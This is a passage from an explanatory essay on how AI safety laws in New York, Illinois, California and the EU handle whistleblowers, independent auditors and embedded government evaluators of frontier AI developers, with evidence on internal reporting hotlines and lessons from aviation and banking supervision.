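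People can abuse these rights. Someone who expects to be dismissed for poor work can file a safety report to gain protection, and an ambitious executive can use the anonymous channel against a rival. The law requires good faith or reasonable cause, but someone can still file an accurate report in order to harm a colleague. Even then, the public is better off with the warning than without it.

New York's act does not protect employees, as the law firm DWT noted in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting workers who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. Illinois requires an anonymous reporting channel much like California's. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect good-faith reports of violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

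### Auditors by law

Illinois went further than the other two states when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and describe every departure from the act. The bill passed the state House by 110 votes to none.

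The audits check whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company with a weak framework can still pass. An annual audit comes too late to stop most launches, but it could still influence them, because a manager who removes a recommendation knows that an auditor may later compare the drafts. However, the company hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The act requires auditors to be screened for conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even without any other tie to the company.

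California has taken nearly the opposite approach. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate outside evaluators without requiring anyone to hire them. One requires the state to set up a system for designating expert verification organizations by January 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The other creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed an amendment clarifying that developers don't have to use either, but still opposed the bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that BSA expected them to add to regulatory fragmentation. OpenAI supported both bills.

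According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an early version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join an AI company can therefore give it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported.

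### Europe assigns the responsibility

The EU regulates a company's internal organization more closely. The AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the act's duties still apply to it.

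Companies that sign must assign responsibility for serious risks at several levels. For example, a committee of the board could oversee them, while the heads of research and product manage the risks from their own work. Another senior executive, who can't also run research or product development, monitors how they manage those risks. This makes it harder for a head of product to shift the blame by delegating a decision. But the company still picks these people, and the chief executive may influence their pay.

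The code also forbids signatories to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about serious risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Retaliation includes poor evaluations and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. This matters because a manager can usually punish an objector without firing them. Under the code, one sign of a healthy company is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. If companies published these surveys, outsiders could compare how safe employees feel speaking up at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

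Signatories are supposed to use independent outside evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe. An executive in a hurry will be tempted to exaggerate the similarity.

### Government evaluators inside the company

The United States has no comparable federal law. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators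 inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An evaluator who works in an AI developer's offices could see things that an annual audit would miss. They might notice that a tester had stopped coming to meetings, or read a risk report before and after a director edited it. Staff could raise doubts with them informally, without filing anything. A manager who planned to hold back a bad result until after the launch would have to hide it from someone working in the same building.

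Outside supervisors can have internal politics of their own, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did. Many of its examiners worked inside the banks they supervised, yet they failed to prevent the 2008 crisis. The New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their own superiors and sought consensus until their findings were watered down.

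AI evaluators would face a stronger temptation, because the companies they inspected could offer them several times a government salary. Congress could require a long gap before evaluators join a company they inspected, though this would make it harder to recruit good evaluators. It could also require evaluators to switch companies every few years, before they come to think of the staff as colleagues.

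Requiring government approval would stop an executive from launching a model over the regulator's objection, but it would also give the executive the best available excuse if an approved model caused harm. Holding the company liable anyway, as the SAFE AI Act would, makes that excuse less useful.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. But the White House has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists New York's and California's laws as possible targets. A company that expects a law to be struck down has less reason to reorganize its reviews around it.

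### More complaints, fewer lawsuits

The case for protecting internal reports rests on the assumption that they help companies fix problems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested this in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. They found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

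In 2018 they had summarized an earlier version of the analysis in Harvard Business Review. That version covered more than 1.2 million reports from 936 listed American companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline one standard deviation more than average (a typical gap between companies) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

This doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may encourage complaints and also treat people decently enough to avoid being sued. If so, forcing a badly run company to install a hotline would do little. But companies with more misconduct should have more complaints and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of reporting. Nobody assigned hotlines at random, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

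Many hotline complaints are also about everyday matters such as harassment, which are common enough to affect a company's legal bills. A report about a model's ability to help make a weapon might matter far more, but it wouldn't show up in such data unless something terrible happened. The finding is most useful as a warning to boards that a quarter without reports doesn't mean all is well, because employees may have given up on the channel.

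### Leaks, delays and empty memos

AI companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. A leak from an evaluator's laptop could expose trade secrets or a method for getting dangerous answers out of a model. The state laws let companies redact what they publish, and California exempts incident and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Evaluators can also work on the company's premises, as METR did. But a company can also use redactions to hide embarrassing information. In California it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redaction was justified.

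Outside tests also take time, and delaying a safe model by a month hurts its users as well as its owner. A fixed testing period, set before anyone knows the results, would let product managers plan around it and keep them from rushing the evaluator when the schedule slips. An annual audit avoids the delay but cannot stop a launch.

The loss of candour is harder to fix. If an auditor, a prosecutor or a rival's lawyer might read every memo, the company's lawyers will advise staff to write less and phone more. Dissent at the Federal Reserve fell after its committee agreed to publish transcripts. In an AI company, testers would probably first stop writing blunt notes that something looks wrong, which are also the best evidence an investigator could have.

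Aviation has a partial answer in a confidential system, run by NASA, that has let American pilots report their own mistakes since 1976. NASA removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly stop regulators from using a reviewer's honest but mistaken risk estimate against that reviewer, while still punishing anyone who altered or suppressed it. It could also require a written estimate from each reviewer before a release and treat failure to provide one as a violation.
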